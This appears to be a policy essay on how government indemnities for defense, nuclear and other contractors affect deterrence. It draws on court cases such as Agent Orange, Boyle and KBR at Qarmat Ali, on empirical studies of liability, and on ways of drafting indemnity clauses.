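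Ministers are supposed to notify Parliament before such an indemnity takes effect so that members can object. In this case the notice did not reach members in time, which the government blamed on a clerical error. Several members complained that the government had committed taxpayers to a potentially enormous liability without proper scrutiny. American defense indemnities do not require even that much notice.

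Parliament's later criticism was mainly about performance. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, complained that the consortium had received £54 million in fees in a year when only two of the site's 14 major projects were on track. Taxpayers bore almost all the cost of the delays. The government announced in January 2015 that it would end the arrangement, and the site's operating company returned to public ownership in April 2016.

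The late projects show that the consortium could earn good money while performing poorly, but this was because of how the authority paid for the work, not because of the indemnity. The indemnity covered nuclear accidents, and seven years without a major accident is too short a period to show whether Sellafield's managers were careful.

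## What happened when defense contractors were indemnified?

The nuclear contractors knew when they started work that the government would cover their accidents, but defense contractors have sometimes waited decades for a court to decide whether they had any protection. An indemnity can make a company careless only if the company expects to be covered, so any judgment of the defense cases has to consider what the contractor could have expected at the time.

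### Aviation fuel and the word "charges"

In April 2023, a court ordered the government to reimburse oil companies for wartime pollution under contracts they had signed about 80 years earlier. In 1942 and 1943, Shell, Atlantic Richfield, Texaco and Union Oil agreed to supply high-octane fuel for military aircraft. The Federal Circuit's *Shell Oil Company v. United States* (2014) explains that the government could give orders to existing refineries but could not force companies to build new ones. To get new refineries built, the government offered three-year contracts, with prices meant to yield a profit of 6% to 7%, and took on some of the companies' risks. In a clause headed "Taxes," it promised to pay "any new or additional taxes, fees, or charges" that a law might impose on them for making the fuel.

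Production rose from about 40,000 barrels a day in December 1941 to 514,000 in 1945. The process used sulfuric acid, and the companies soon had more spent acid than they could reuse. The government twice refused applications to build plants that would reprocess it, and would not give priority to the rail cars needed to carry it away. The companies paid a former Shell engineer, Eli McColl, to dump the waste in Fullerton, California, where he had a permit from the city.

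Congress later passed CERCLA (the Superfund law), which can make companies pay to clean up waste they dumped legally long before. The United States and California sued the oil companies under it in 1991, and the companies ended up responsible for almost 95% of the waste at the site. They then claimed the money back under the 1940s contracts, arguing that a cleanup bill was a "charge."

The Federal Circuit agreed, two to one. It read "charges" to mean costs, and reasoned that the companies had accepted low profits because the government was taking on risks outside their control. Judge Jimmie Reyna dissented. He thought a clause headed "Taxes" covered only taxes, and that large oil companies would have known how to write a general indemnity if they had wanted one. His reading of the clause seems more natural, but the majority's result put the cost on the government, which had refused to allow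 the reprocessing plants.

The government also argued that the companies had given up any further claims when they closed out the contracts in the late 1940s. It had the burden of proving this, but nobody could find the closing agreements, so it lost this argument too.

The companies have won three awards so far. The first, in 2017, was for $99.5 million, and the second came in 2020. In the third, *Shell U.S.A. Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Court of Federal Claims awarded $60.7 million plus interest. About $51.4 million of this returned money that the companies had paid to the federal government itself for the cleanup. More than half of the award, about $32.2 million, reimbursed interest that the companies had owed on the cleanup costs. The government appealed, but the two sides agreed to drop the appeal that September (*Shell USA, Inc. v. United States*, Federal Circuit, 2023).

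GAO notes that these contracts did not use the modern indemnity authorities. They relied on the law Congress passed after Pearl Harbor, which the Federal Circuit held was broad enough to overcome the Antideficiency Act's limits on spending. In 1942 the government took on the cleanup costs through a clause about taxes, probably without anyone realizing it. Under the modern procedure, an agency head would have had to approve an indemnity for a defined risk.

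The reimbursement cannot have made the companies careless in the 1940s. The dumping was legal, Congress would not pass the cleanup law for decades, and there is no sign that anyone then thought of the tax clause as protection against environmental claims. The clause also doesn't explain why the companies made different choices about their waste, since they had similar clauses. Texaco burned its waste until late 1944, while Shell supplied at least 60% of what went to the McColl site.

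These rulings could still affect contractors whose contracts include broad promises of indemnity today. In an earlier case about a wartime contract with the chemical company DuPont, the Federal Circuit held that a promise to cover losses "of any kind whatsoever" included liabilities that nobody could have foreseen. Such a promise might be very valuable to a company working with a new technology, because it would cover liability even under laws that Congress has not yet written. DuPont's clause excluded losses caused by the negligence of its corporate officers. The modern standard clause is more generous, covering outsiders' claims even after willful misconduct by senior managers.

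### Agent Orange and the indemnity nobody wrote

The makers of Agent Orange had no indemnity clause in their contracts. From 1964 to 1968, the U.S. military bought the herbicide to destroy the enemy's cover and crops in Southeast Asia. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the military prescribed the formula and told the companies to mark the drums with a three-inch orange band and nothing else to identify the contents. It placed compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act.

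In the late 1970s, Vietnam veterans and their families began suing nine manufacturers of Agent Orange. They argued that dioxin, a toxic byproduct in the herbicide, had damaged the veterans' health. The companies settled in May 1984, a few hours before the trial was due to start. They created a $180 million fund and divided the cost by market share. Hercules paid about $18.8 million, and Thompson, a smaller company, paid about $3.1 million. Together, the two had also spent more than $9 million on their defense.

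Both companies asked the government to pay them back. Since their contracts contained no indemnity, they had to show that the government had made an unwritten promise. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–2. The majority thought it unlikely that a contracting officer who knew about the Antideficiency Act would have agreed to an open-ended indemnity. Congress had also passed detailed laws about when agencies could indemnify contractors, which would have been unnecessary if unwritten indemnities were valid.

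The companies also relied on the courts' assumption that when the government tells a contractor exactly how to make something, it is promising that the instructions will work. The Court accepted this assumption but refused to extend the promise to claims by people whom the product later injured.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and would have let the companies try to prove their case. They alleged that the government had known much more than they did about the danger, and had let soldiers use empty containers for showers and barbecues. A company that doesn't know about a risk cannot raise its price to cover it. Breyer also thought the government might have implicitly promised a limited indemnity, worth about as much as the insurance an informed company would have bought.

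The manufacturers therefore bore the whole loss, but this may not have deterred much. If the companies' account was right, they were paying for a formula they could not change and a danger they did not know about. Liability deters harm better when it falls on whoever could have prevented it, which on this account was the military. But the veterans could not sue the military, because the Supreme Court had long barred service members from suing over injuries connected with their service.

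The decision probably does more to strengthen deterrence in later contracts. A contractor that cannot rely on an unwritten indemnity has to ask for a written one before it starts, when the agency can still examine the risk and insist on better precautions. This is less help to a company working under a compulsory order, because it can't turn down the work if the agency refuses to indemnify it.

### How following a design can remove liability

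Nearly 300 people refused to join the Agent Orange settlement, continued with their own lawsuits, and lost. An appeals court held that the manufacturers were not liable because they had made the herbicide to the government's specifications. The companies that settled might have won with the same defense, but the law on it was unclear in 1984, and two trial judges in the case had already disagreed about it.

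The Supreme Court settled the law four years later, in a case about a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise in April 1983. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, so water pressure would hold it shut in a submerged helicopter, and because other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

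In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

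The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether a jury could still find against Sikorsky under this test.

The first condition limits the defense to designs that a government official actually considered. If the military had ordered a standard helicopter by model number, the manufacturer would still be liable for the hatch, because nobody in the government would have chosen the hatch's design. The second leaves the manufacturer liable if it builds a good design badly.

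The Court added the third condition so that manufacturers would not have an incentive to hide dangers. Without it, a manufacturer that discovered a danger could lose the contract by reporting it, but would owe nothing if it kept quiet. The condition applies only to dangers the manufacturer knows about. Suppose a $1 million test would show whether the hatch opens underwater. A manufacturer that runs the test and finds the defect has to report it, and may then face delays and an expensive redesign. If it never runs the test, it has nothing to report and can still use the defense.

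Justice William Brennan similarly warned in his dissent that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official without the expertise to notice a defect. The contractor would then escape liability for even an obvious mistake, as long as it hadn't noticed the mistake either.

The Court considered a stricter rule from another appeals court. To avoid liability under that rule, a contractor that played a real part in the design would have had to warn the government of the risks and of any alternative designs the contractor could reasonably be expected to know about, and the government would have had to approve the dangerous design anyway. The majority rejected this rule, partly because it might discourage contractors from helping with designs. That worry is reasonable, but the stricter rule would have given engineers a much stronger reason to look for problems.

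The defense can weaken deterrence as much as a free, full indemnity does. Suppose the $60 million precaution in the earlier example was a design feature, and the agency approved specifications without it. The contractor would gain nothing by adding it, even without an indemnity. An indemnity requires the head of an agency to consider the risk and sign, whereas a contractor can get this defense from an ordinary official's approval of a design. The government pays nothing when the defense succeeds.

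When a legal defense frees the contractor from liability, the victims are worse off than under an indemnity, because nobody pays them. Adding an indemnity to the contract would not necessarily help, since the government promises to pay only what the contractor owes. The standard clause also lets the government take over the contractor's case in court, where it could raise the same defense.

The majority argued that suppliers would raise their prices to cover their liability, so the government would end up paying. Brennan replied that liability also leads suppliers to design safer equipment, which saves the government money because fewer soldiers die. Brennan's argument seems stronger because, as with fines, a supplier with a fixed-price contract still saves money by avoiding liability. The majority was right that the military sometimes has to accept danger in exchange for a more effective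 weapon, but its test also protects designs where nobody made that choice.

### KBR at Qarmat Ali

The case closest to a modern defense indemnity began during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army hired KBR, a Houston company then part of the oil-services firm Halliburton, to help restore Iraq's oil production. The Army had set up a special task force to manage this work, according to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts. One of the sites was a water treatment plant at Qarmat Ali.

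Members of the Oregon National Guard protected KBR's employees at the plant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Bixby et al v. KBR, Inc. et al* (2013) records their claim that between May and September 2003 they were exposed to sodium dichromate, an industrial chemical containing a form of chromium that can cause cancer. KBR had not brought the chemical, which was Iraqi, to the plant. But Houston Press' *Declassified KBR Contract Shows How It Gets a Free Pass* quotes the Defense Department inspector general's finding that KBR was slow to recognize and deal with the contamination because it had not fully followed the safety standards in its contract.

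The soldiers did not know that the Army had agreed to indemnify KBR. *KBR May Be Abusing Indemnification Provision in Iraq Contract*, by POGO, a group that monitors government spending, describes a classified provision covering all property damage, injury and death at the plant, and related legal costs. The provision came to light only because the soldiers sued. The government fully declassified the contract the week the war officially ended, according to *Schrader, Blumenauer, Wyden, Merkley Secure Provision in NDAA to Bring Transparency*, a press release from members of Congress.

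Army Secretary John McHugh wrote that KBR was the only company providing services in a military operation to receive an indemnity in an Army contract since 2001, according to Mother Jones' *Does KBR Have a Secret Get-out-of-Court-Free Card?* (2010). The Army granted it under Public Law 85-804, which agencies more often use for nuclear work or highly volatile fuels. McHugh added that the indemnity would not necessarily relieve KBR of liability for what happened at Qarmat Ali.

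Twelve of the soldiers went to trial in October 2012. The jury awarded each of them $850,000 in compensation and $6.25 million in punitive damages, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon jury awards $75 million in punitive damages against defense contractor* (2012). The total was about $85 million. KBR asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but he refused. Courthouse News quotes his conclusion that KBR's staff had misrepresented the extent of the risk to the soldiers and their commanders.

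The soldiers lost the award on appeal in May 2015, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Rocky Bixby v. Kbr, Inc* (2015) that the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over KBR. KBR had argued that the soldiers sued in the wrong place, according to AP's *Court overturns $85 million award for Oregon soldiers*. The ruling did not clear KBR of harming them. Other courts had taken different views of the jurisdictional question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*. After the ruling, the Oregon court dismissed the case, according to the Ninth Circuit (2016).

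In August 2015, three months after the soldiers lost their award, the board of contract appeals decided that the indemnity covered KBR's legal costs and ordered the Army to reimburse the company for more than $30 million. POGO's *Army Ordered to Pay KBR's Legal Expenses* reported that KBR had spent this money defending lawsuits over toxic exposure in Iraq.

The indemnity may have made KBR less careful about the contamination, because it could expect the Army to pay if people got hurt. But KBR also had its own employees at the plant, and it was working in a war zone under pressure to restore oil production. Nobody can compare its conduct with that of a similar company without an indemnity. The inspector general found that KBR failed to follow safety rules, but contractors without indemnities do this too.

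The effect on the litigation is easier to see. A company that expects to recover its legal costs has less reason to settle early and can afford to pursue every appeal. But the Army did not pay KBR until the board ordered it to, so KBR could not be certain of recovering its costs and would still have had some reason to limit them.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the soldiers' award, so nobody had to decide whether the indemnity covered punitive damages, which made up $75 million, or 88%, of the award. If it did, taxpayers would have paid what the jury meant as punishment for KBR. If it did not, KBR would have faced a serious penalty despite the indemnity.

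Congress responded by asking for more disclosure. *NDAA Shines Spotlight On Contractor Indemnification* describes a provision that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote for the 2013 defense bill. It required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress, with a written justification, after signing a contract that indemnified a company for bodily injury caused by negligence, or for wrongful death.

Disclosure of this kind could make officials more cautious about granting indemnities, since they would have to defend their reasons. It does little to make an indemnified contractor more careful, because the contractor's share of any loss stays the same. The report also came after the government had signed the agreement, which Congress could criticize but not easily undo.

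### When the contractor knew

| Case | What protection could the contractor expect at the time? | Who bore the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation fuel | A tax clause that nobody seems to have read as covering pollution | The companies at first, then the government |
| Agent Orange | No written indemnity, and an uncertain legal defense | The manufacturers, and veterans whose losses exceeded what they received |
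| Boyle's helicopter | An uncertain legal defense, which the Court confirmed five years after the crash | Boyle's family, if the defense succeeded |
| Qarmat Ali | A written indemnity, though its exact reach was disputed | The 12 soldiers, while the Army paid KBR's legal costs |

Of these contractors, only KBR had a written indemnity that it could clearly have considered while doing the work. The oil companies received far more money, but the courts awarded it roughly 70 years after the dumping. The size of a government payment is therefore a poor guide to how much an indemnity weakened deterrence. An indemnity that never pays out can weaken deterrence more than one that pays a large sum, if the contractor relies on it in its daily work.

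Even a late court ruling can influence future contractors. Since 1988, manufacturers have known that an approved design may protect them from lawsuits, and they can consider this when deciding how much to test. A court that interprets an old contract generously may also encourage companies to ask for vague promises in new ones.

Late rulings also leave the government unable to bargain over an indemnity. Before it signs one, an agency can ask for a lower price, more insurance or better safety measures in return. By the time a court finds an indemnity in an old contract, the work is over and it is too late to ask. The Federal Circuit believed that the oil companies had already paid for their protection by accepting low profits. They may have accepted lower profits in return for protection against unexpected costs in general, but they can hardly have given a discount for a cleanup law that did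 not yet exist.

The government had been advised to manage indemnities more carefully long before Qarmat Ali. In 1988 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, issued Recommendation 88-2, based on a study by Grad. The recommendation listed factors for agencies to consider before indemnifying a contractor. It also suggested that agencies without the technical expertise to judge a risk get help from other agencies, and called for the government to compile information on its existing indemnity clauses and any claims under them.

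Both suggestions would have been useful for deterrence. An expert from another agency might notice a missing precaution before the contractor starts work, and a record of claims could show which contractors keep having accidents. But the Pentagon's records were still incomplete when GAO examined them. In 2024, 36 years after the Administrative Conference made a similar suggestion, GAO recommended that the Pentagon encourage its contracting officers to consider using its existing insurance specialists, and the Pentagon agreed.

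## What do measurements of firms' behavior show?

No published study seems to have compared the accident rates of otherwise similar contractors with and without an indemnity. Such a study would be very hard to do. The Pentagon has no complete record of which contracts include an indemnity. Agencies also indemnify the most dangerous work, so indemnified contractors might have more accidents even if they were as careful as other contractors.

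The worst accidents are also rare. Suppose that contractors without an indemnity each had a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that an indemnity raised this by a fifth, to 0.12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 430 years of records on 1,000 contractors with an indemnity and the same on 1,000 without one.

Economists have instead studied industries in which some firms gained or lost protection from liability while similar firms did not.

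### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The closest of these studies concerns underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations. In the late 1980s, the federal government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up leaks and compensate anyone they harmed. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund to cover these costs. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 a year per tank, however old or badly maintained it was. Gasoline taxes paid for most of the rest, so the states were in effect selling owners an indemnity for far less than it was worth.

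By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after this change.

Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. One insurer's yearly rates ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one but saved its owner premiums worth more than $5,300 over 30 years. Under a state fund, the owner would have saved nothing by buying the double-walled tank.

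| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–1994 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, as many stations closed and stricter federal standards took effect, but they fell most in Michigan. Michigan's rate dropped by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that comes to about 3,200 leaks avoided and about $400 million saved in cleanup costs.

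However, Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities instead of 2.56. On that comparison, private insurance prevented closer to 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

The study also avoids a common problem in research on insurance. Earlier work on Kansas banks found that members of a deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail, but could not establish whether insurance made banks reckless or reckless banks chose to insure. The state funds for tank owners were so cheap that practically every owner used them, so reckless owners were not especially likely to be insured.

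Stations closed at about the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so closures alone do not explain the difference. Among stations still open, yearly leaks fell from 8.81 to 5.78 per 100 in Michigan and from 5.74 to 4.48 in Illinois. Some of Michigan's drop may have occurred because its most leak-prone stations closed first, rather than because the others took more care.

The main weakness is that only one state switched, so anything else that changed in Michigan around 1995 could account for part of the result. The records also lack installation dates for 53% of the tanks in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, so the figures for open stations are less reliable than the totals. Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because a buyer or inspector would probably find the leak eventually, and failing to report one could cost $11,000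 a day.

Some state funds could refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but a federal official told Yin and colleagues that the funds did not always do so. Owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and a refusal might have left the ground polluted. A government that threatens to withdraw a careless contractor's indemnity under a misconduct exclusion faces the same difficulty if withdrawing it would leave victims unpaid.

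Fines would not necessarily have worked better than insurance. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out that small tank owners can escape a fine for a leak by declaring bankruptcy. An insurance premium avoids this problem because the owner pays it before anything leaks.

### Parent companies that gained protection

Akey and Appel studied a change in the opposite direction, which made companies less liable. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the United States would make a parent company pay a subsidiary's cleanup costs under the Superfund law if the parent controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, merely could have controlled it. Courts elsewhere followed a much narrower rule. That year, the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is normally liable only if it operated the polluting plant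 itself or abused the corporate structure.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in places where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in places where parents already had it. The data cover plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Over the five years after the ruling, the newly protected group released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the other group. It also cut pollution-reducing changes to production, such as modifying equipment, by 15% to 17%. Neither output nor employment changed measurably, so the extra pollution probably came from taking less care rather than making more goods.

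The rise in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health. This fits the theory, since a healthy subsidiary would have to pay for its own cleanup, so the parent's protection from liability would not matter. Pollution also rose more at companies whose executives gained from a volatile share price, for example because they held stock options. The way a company pays its managers may therefore affect how it responds to an indemnity.

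The plants reported their own emissions, although false reports can bring penalties. Nearly 85% of the records, each covering one chemical at one plant in one year, showed no ground pollution, so the estimate depends on a minority of plants. The ruling may also have made the Environmental Protection Agency less willing to pursue weak subsidiaries, in which case part of the effect came from weaker enforcement. And the study measured routine pollution, which a company controls more directly than accidents.

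### Oil producers that had to post bonds

A small oil or gas producer in Texas could pollute groundwater or leave its wells unplugged, then go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. In June 2001, the state passed a law that exposed producers to more of these costs by requiring them to post a bond or other financial guarantee. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of the guarantee depended on the producer's finances and safety record.

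Producers had to comply with the bond requirement when they renewed their yearly licenses, and the state assigned each one a renewal month between March 2002 and February 2003. Because producers could not choose their month, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare output between those that already had a bond and those still waiting to renew.

According to the paper's online appendix, small producers cut their output by about 5% once they were bonded. Among the smallest fifth of producers, about 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%.

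Departing producers left 65% fewer orphan wells for each lease they had operated. Orphan wells are unplugged wells with no owner able to pay for them. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and well blowouts by 69%.

The blowout figure is the most striking but also the least certain. It covers the whole state because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular producers. Using Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated a fall of 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%.

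The American Economic Association adds that large producers' violations did not change noticeably, and that many of the small producers with the worst records left the market. The bonds therefore worked partly by removing unsafe firms rather than making them careful. That still reduces harm, but a government that needs one particular contractor may not be able to accept losing it.

Later research suggests that firms can also avoid liability by transferring assets to smaller firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American producers often transfer oil and gas wells to one another, and that wells earning little money are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. Transferred wells produce similar amounts afterward but are less likely to be plugged. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers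 and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells without an established owner in 2025, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. A contractor without an indemnity could similarly avoid liability by giving its most dangerous work to a small subcontractor.

### Police officers who almost never pay

American police officers have something close to a full indemnity. Victims of misconduct can sue officers personally, but the officers' employers nearly always pay. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, collected records from 44 of the country's largest police agencies and 37 smaller ones. In the large agencies, she found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered from 2006 to 2011. In New York City, officers contributed in 34 cases, and the median payment was $2,125, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil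 Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014).

These figures show who paid, but not whether officers would have behaved better if they had expected to pay. Almost every officer had the same protection, so there was no unprotected group to compare them with.

Some cities have recently refused to pay. The Marshall Project's *Who Should Pay Victims of Police Misconduct?* (2025) describes a Denver jury's award of nearly $20 million to six bystanders whom police wounded in 2022. The city argued that the shooting was negligent rather than a violation of constitutional rights, and a judge agreed, so for now only the officer owes the money. Few officers could pay more than a small part of that. In Minneapolis, an appeals court let the city refuse to cover five officers accused of using excessive force during protests in 2020.

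These refusals came years after the incidents, so they cannot have made the officers more careful at the time. They might make other officers more careful in the future. But refusals are a weak threat to officers who are too poor to pay a judgment, and they deprive victims of their most reliable source of compensation.

An employer that pays for police misconduct has a reason to train and discipline its officers better, but it may be a weak one. LPE Project's *Who Should Pay for Police Misconduct* calculates that payouts in Minneapolis averaged $2.81 million a year from 2003 to 2019, or about 0.14% of the city's 2020 budget. A government that takes on someone else's liability will not necessarily supervise them more closely.

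### When the party carrying the risk improves care

Private insurers have more reason to supervise the firms they cover, because large claims reduce their profits. Commercial nuclear power is the usual example. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how nuclear insurers model accidents, inspect plants and rate their safety. A group of insurers jointly provides part of the cover, and a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, provides another part.

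Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the risk well, with very little data. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000 years. For a fleet of 95 reactors, that means an incident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and about every 210 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate turned out to be right to within a factor of ten.

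Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. This is plausible but hard to prove. Every commercial plant had insurers, a federal regulator, and an owner with a valuable reactor to protect, so there are no similar uninsured plants to compare. The Department of Energy's contractors do nuclear work without private insurers, but they run weapons plants and laboratories, which have different kinds of accidents.

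Trout (2025) argues that insurance can reduce harm overall, despite moral hazard, only if two conditions hold.

The first condition for insurance to improve firms' level of care is that they would take too little care without it. A firm might take too little care because it lacks the assets to pay damages in full, expects a bailout, is racing its competitors or is overconfident. It might also neglect safety research because its rivals would get much of the benefit.

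The second condition is that the insurer does enough to outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages. It can inspect the firm, make it bear part of any loss, charge less for safer work, or refuse customers who don't meet a standard. Whether an insurer makes this effort depends on the kind of risk it covers and the kind of market it works in.

Trout thinks insurance can do the most good for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Market pressure does little to prevent these accidents, so insurers have more room to improve safety. Insurers also have to reduce the risk because a single claim could be enormous, and they cannot rely on many small, predictable losses averaging out.

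It also helps if one insurer covers most of an industry. Such an insurer gains from safety research that protects all its customers, whereas a small insurer would share the benefit with its competitors. Competition can lead insurers to charge too little for risk to win customers, or to accept paperwork in place of real precautions.

Liability law also affects whether insurers prevent harm, because they can sometimes save more money by avoiding blame. After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. The company was then less likely to learn how to prevent the next attack. Trout therefore favors making firms liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, which would remove the reason to hide negligence.

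He also argues that even a crude premium, based only on a firm's size and how widely it uses a technology, discourages the firm from doing more dangerous work than is worthwhile, though it does not reward precautions.

Trout's conditions seem sensible, but he draws them mainly from economic theory and case studies and does not measure the size of the effects. Other scholars are more pessimistic. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, for example, argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes AI companies safer.

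A government indemnity often fails these conditions. A wealthy contractor that would have to pay for its accidents may already be reasonably careful, so there is little for the indemnity to correct. A judgment-proof contractor has more room to improve, but the government usually charges it nothing for the indemnity, and no official earns more when there are fewer accidents. The government does have an advantage over private insurers because it can inspect classified work. It also covers many contractors that do similar work, so it could share what it learned from one with the others.

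### How far the findings apply to contractors

None of these studies covers indemnified government contractors, which are often larger than the firms studied, face closer supervision and may depend on a single customer.

The Texas results depend most on firm size. Large producers could already pay for much of the damage they might do, so requiring a bond changed little for them. An indemnity could still change a large contractor's behavior, as in the earlier worked example.

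The fuel-tank study gives some reason to doubt that close supervision could make up for the lost incentive. Illinois inspected 30% to 40% of its tanks each year, about the same share as Michigan, and more than 90% of the tanks in both states had the required leak detectors, but leaks still fell less in Illinois. Inspection at these states' level did not make up for the lack of a price that was lower for safer equipment, though government inspectors at a weapons plant may be much more thorough.

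Dependence on one customer could strengthen or weaken a contractor's incentive to be careful. A gas station can have a leak without losing many drivers, but a contractor could lose its whole business after an accident. That might make the contractor more careful than a tank owner with the same protection, unless the government has nobody else to hire. But if the government reimbursed the contractor's insurance premiums, the incentive that worked in Michigan would disappear.

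| Evidence | How well does it apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks in Michigan | Fairly well for the direction of the effect, poorly for its size | The state funds resembled a flat-fee indemnity, but many owners were small and leaks were common |
| Pollution after *Bestfoods* | Partly | The sample includes large companies, but the effect came mainly from weak subsidiaries and concerned routine pollution |
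| Bonds in Texas | Partly for startups, poorly for large contractors | The bonds mainly affected firms that could not pay for the harm they did |
| Police officers | Poorly | Schwartz measured who paid, not how officers behaved |
| Nuclear insurers | Partly | The hazards are similar to those of some contractors, but every commercial plant had insurers |

None of these percentages applies directly to a contractor. The *Bestfoods* ruling protected parent companies only from cleanup costs that their subsidiaries could not pay. A full indemnity also covers costs that the contractor could pay, so it might weaken care by more than the 5% to 9% rise in pollution suggests. But an explosion can kill a contractor's staff and destroy its plant, which gives the contractor a reason for care that a company burying waste in a landfill does not have.

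## How can an indemnity be written so that penalties still deter?

The studies of fuel tanks and oil wells suggest that companies take more care when carelessness costs them money. An agency that wants an indemnified contractor to be careful should therefore leave it with some of the cost of its accidents. But the contractor wanted an indemnity because it could not afford the worst of those accidents, and if it cannot pay its share, the victims may not be fully compensated. Most terms of an indemnity involve this trade-off between deterring carelessness and keeping the contractor's share affordable.

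### Which risks to cover

An indemnity for a narrow risk leaves ordinary liability in place for everything else. According to GAO, NASA's indemnity for its Space Launch System and Orion programs covers dangers such as energized propellants and collisions between parts of the spacecraft and other people's property. If a forklift injured a factory visitor, the contractor and its insurers would presumably pay as usual, so the contractor still has a financial reason to prevent common accidents.

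However, Pentagon officials told GAO that a narrow definition could accidentally exclude risks that the government ought to cover. Contractors worried about whether the Pentagon would cover emerging technologies and cybersecurity. If a catastrophe falls outside the definition, the victims can collect only from the contractor's insurance and assets.

An agency could reduce this problem by defining the risk partly by the size of the loss. An indemnity for any accident that costs outsiders more than $500 million, for example, would leave the contractor to insure smaller accidents, and nobody would have to foresee how a large one might happen. But it would commit the government to pay for catastrophes that nobody at the agency had considered.

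### Whose misconduct removes cover

The Navy tried to make its indemnities stricter after receiving two requests, in December 2021 and June 2022. One was for Conventional Prompt Strike, a hypersonic missile, and the other was for both that missile and the Tomahawk as carried on Virginia-class submarines. Navy officials told GAO that the standard clauses did not hold contractors accountable enough for malfeasance. They rewrote the exclusions for three of the four contractors involved, and the new terms went into the contracts in early 2023.

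| Clause | Whose willful misconduct or bad faith removes cover? | What does the contractor lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clause under Public Law 85-804 | Principal officials | Cover for its own property and for the government's claims |
| Navy's version, for missiles on Virginia-class submarines | Principal officials and operating officials | All cover for the loss |
| Standard research clause | Senior managers | All cover for the loss |
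| Navy's addition to the research clause, for Conventional Prompt Strike | Any employee of the contractor or a subcontractor | All cover for the loss |

Both Navy versions also mention fraud. The Navy defined operating officials as people who oversee, review and sign off on completed work in areas such as submarine construction, quality control and engineering design.

Suppose a welder deliberately hides a bad weld, a quality manager notices but approves it anyway, and the weld later causes an explosion. Under the standard Public Law 85-804 clause, the contractor keeps its full indemnity because neither person is a principal official. Under the Navy's version, the contractor loses its indemnity because of the quality manager's conduct. If the manager had honestly missed the bad weld, the contractor would keep its indemnity under the Navy's version but lose it under the clause for the hypersonic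 missile because of the welder's conduct.

The Navy's changes give a contractor a reason to check that its quality managers are honest, but the indemnity still covers honest carelessness, however serious the result.

Air Force lawyers told GAO that excluding junior employees' misconduct could defeat the purpose of an indemnity, because the contractor might have to bear a catastrophic loss alone, which could harm national security. This objection is much stronger against the clause for the hypersonic missile than against the one for submarines. A company can choose its quality managers carefully and review their work, but a contractor with 10,000 employees cannot ensure that none of them will falsify a test.

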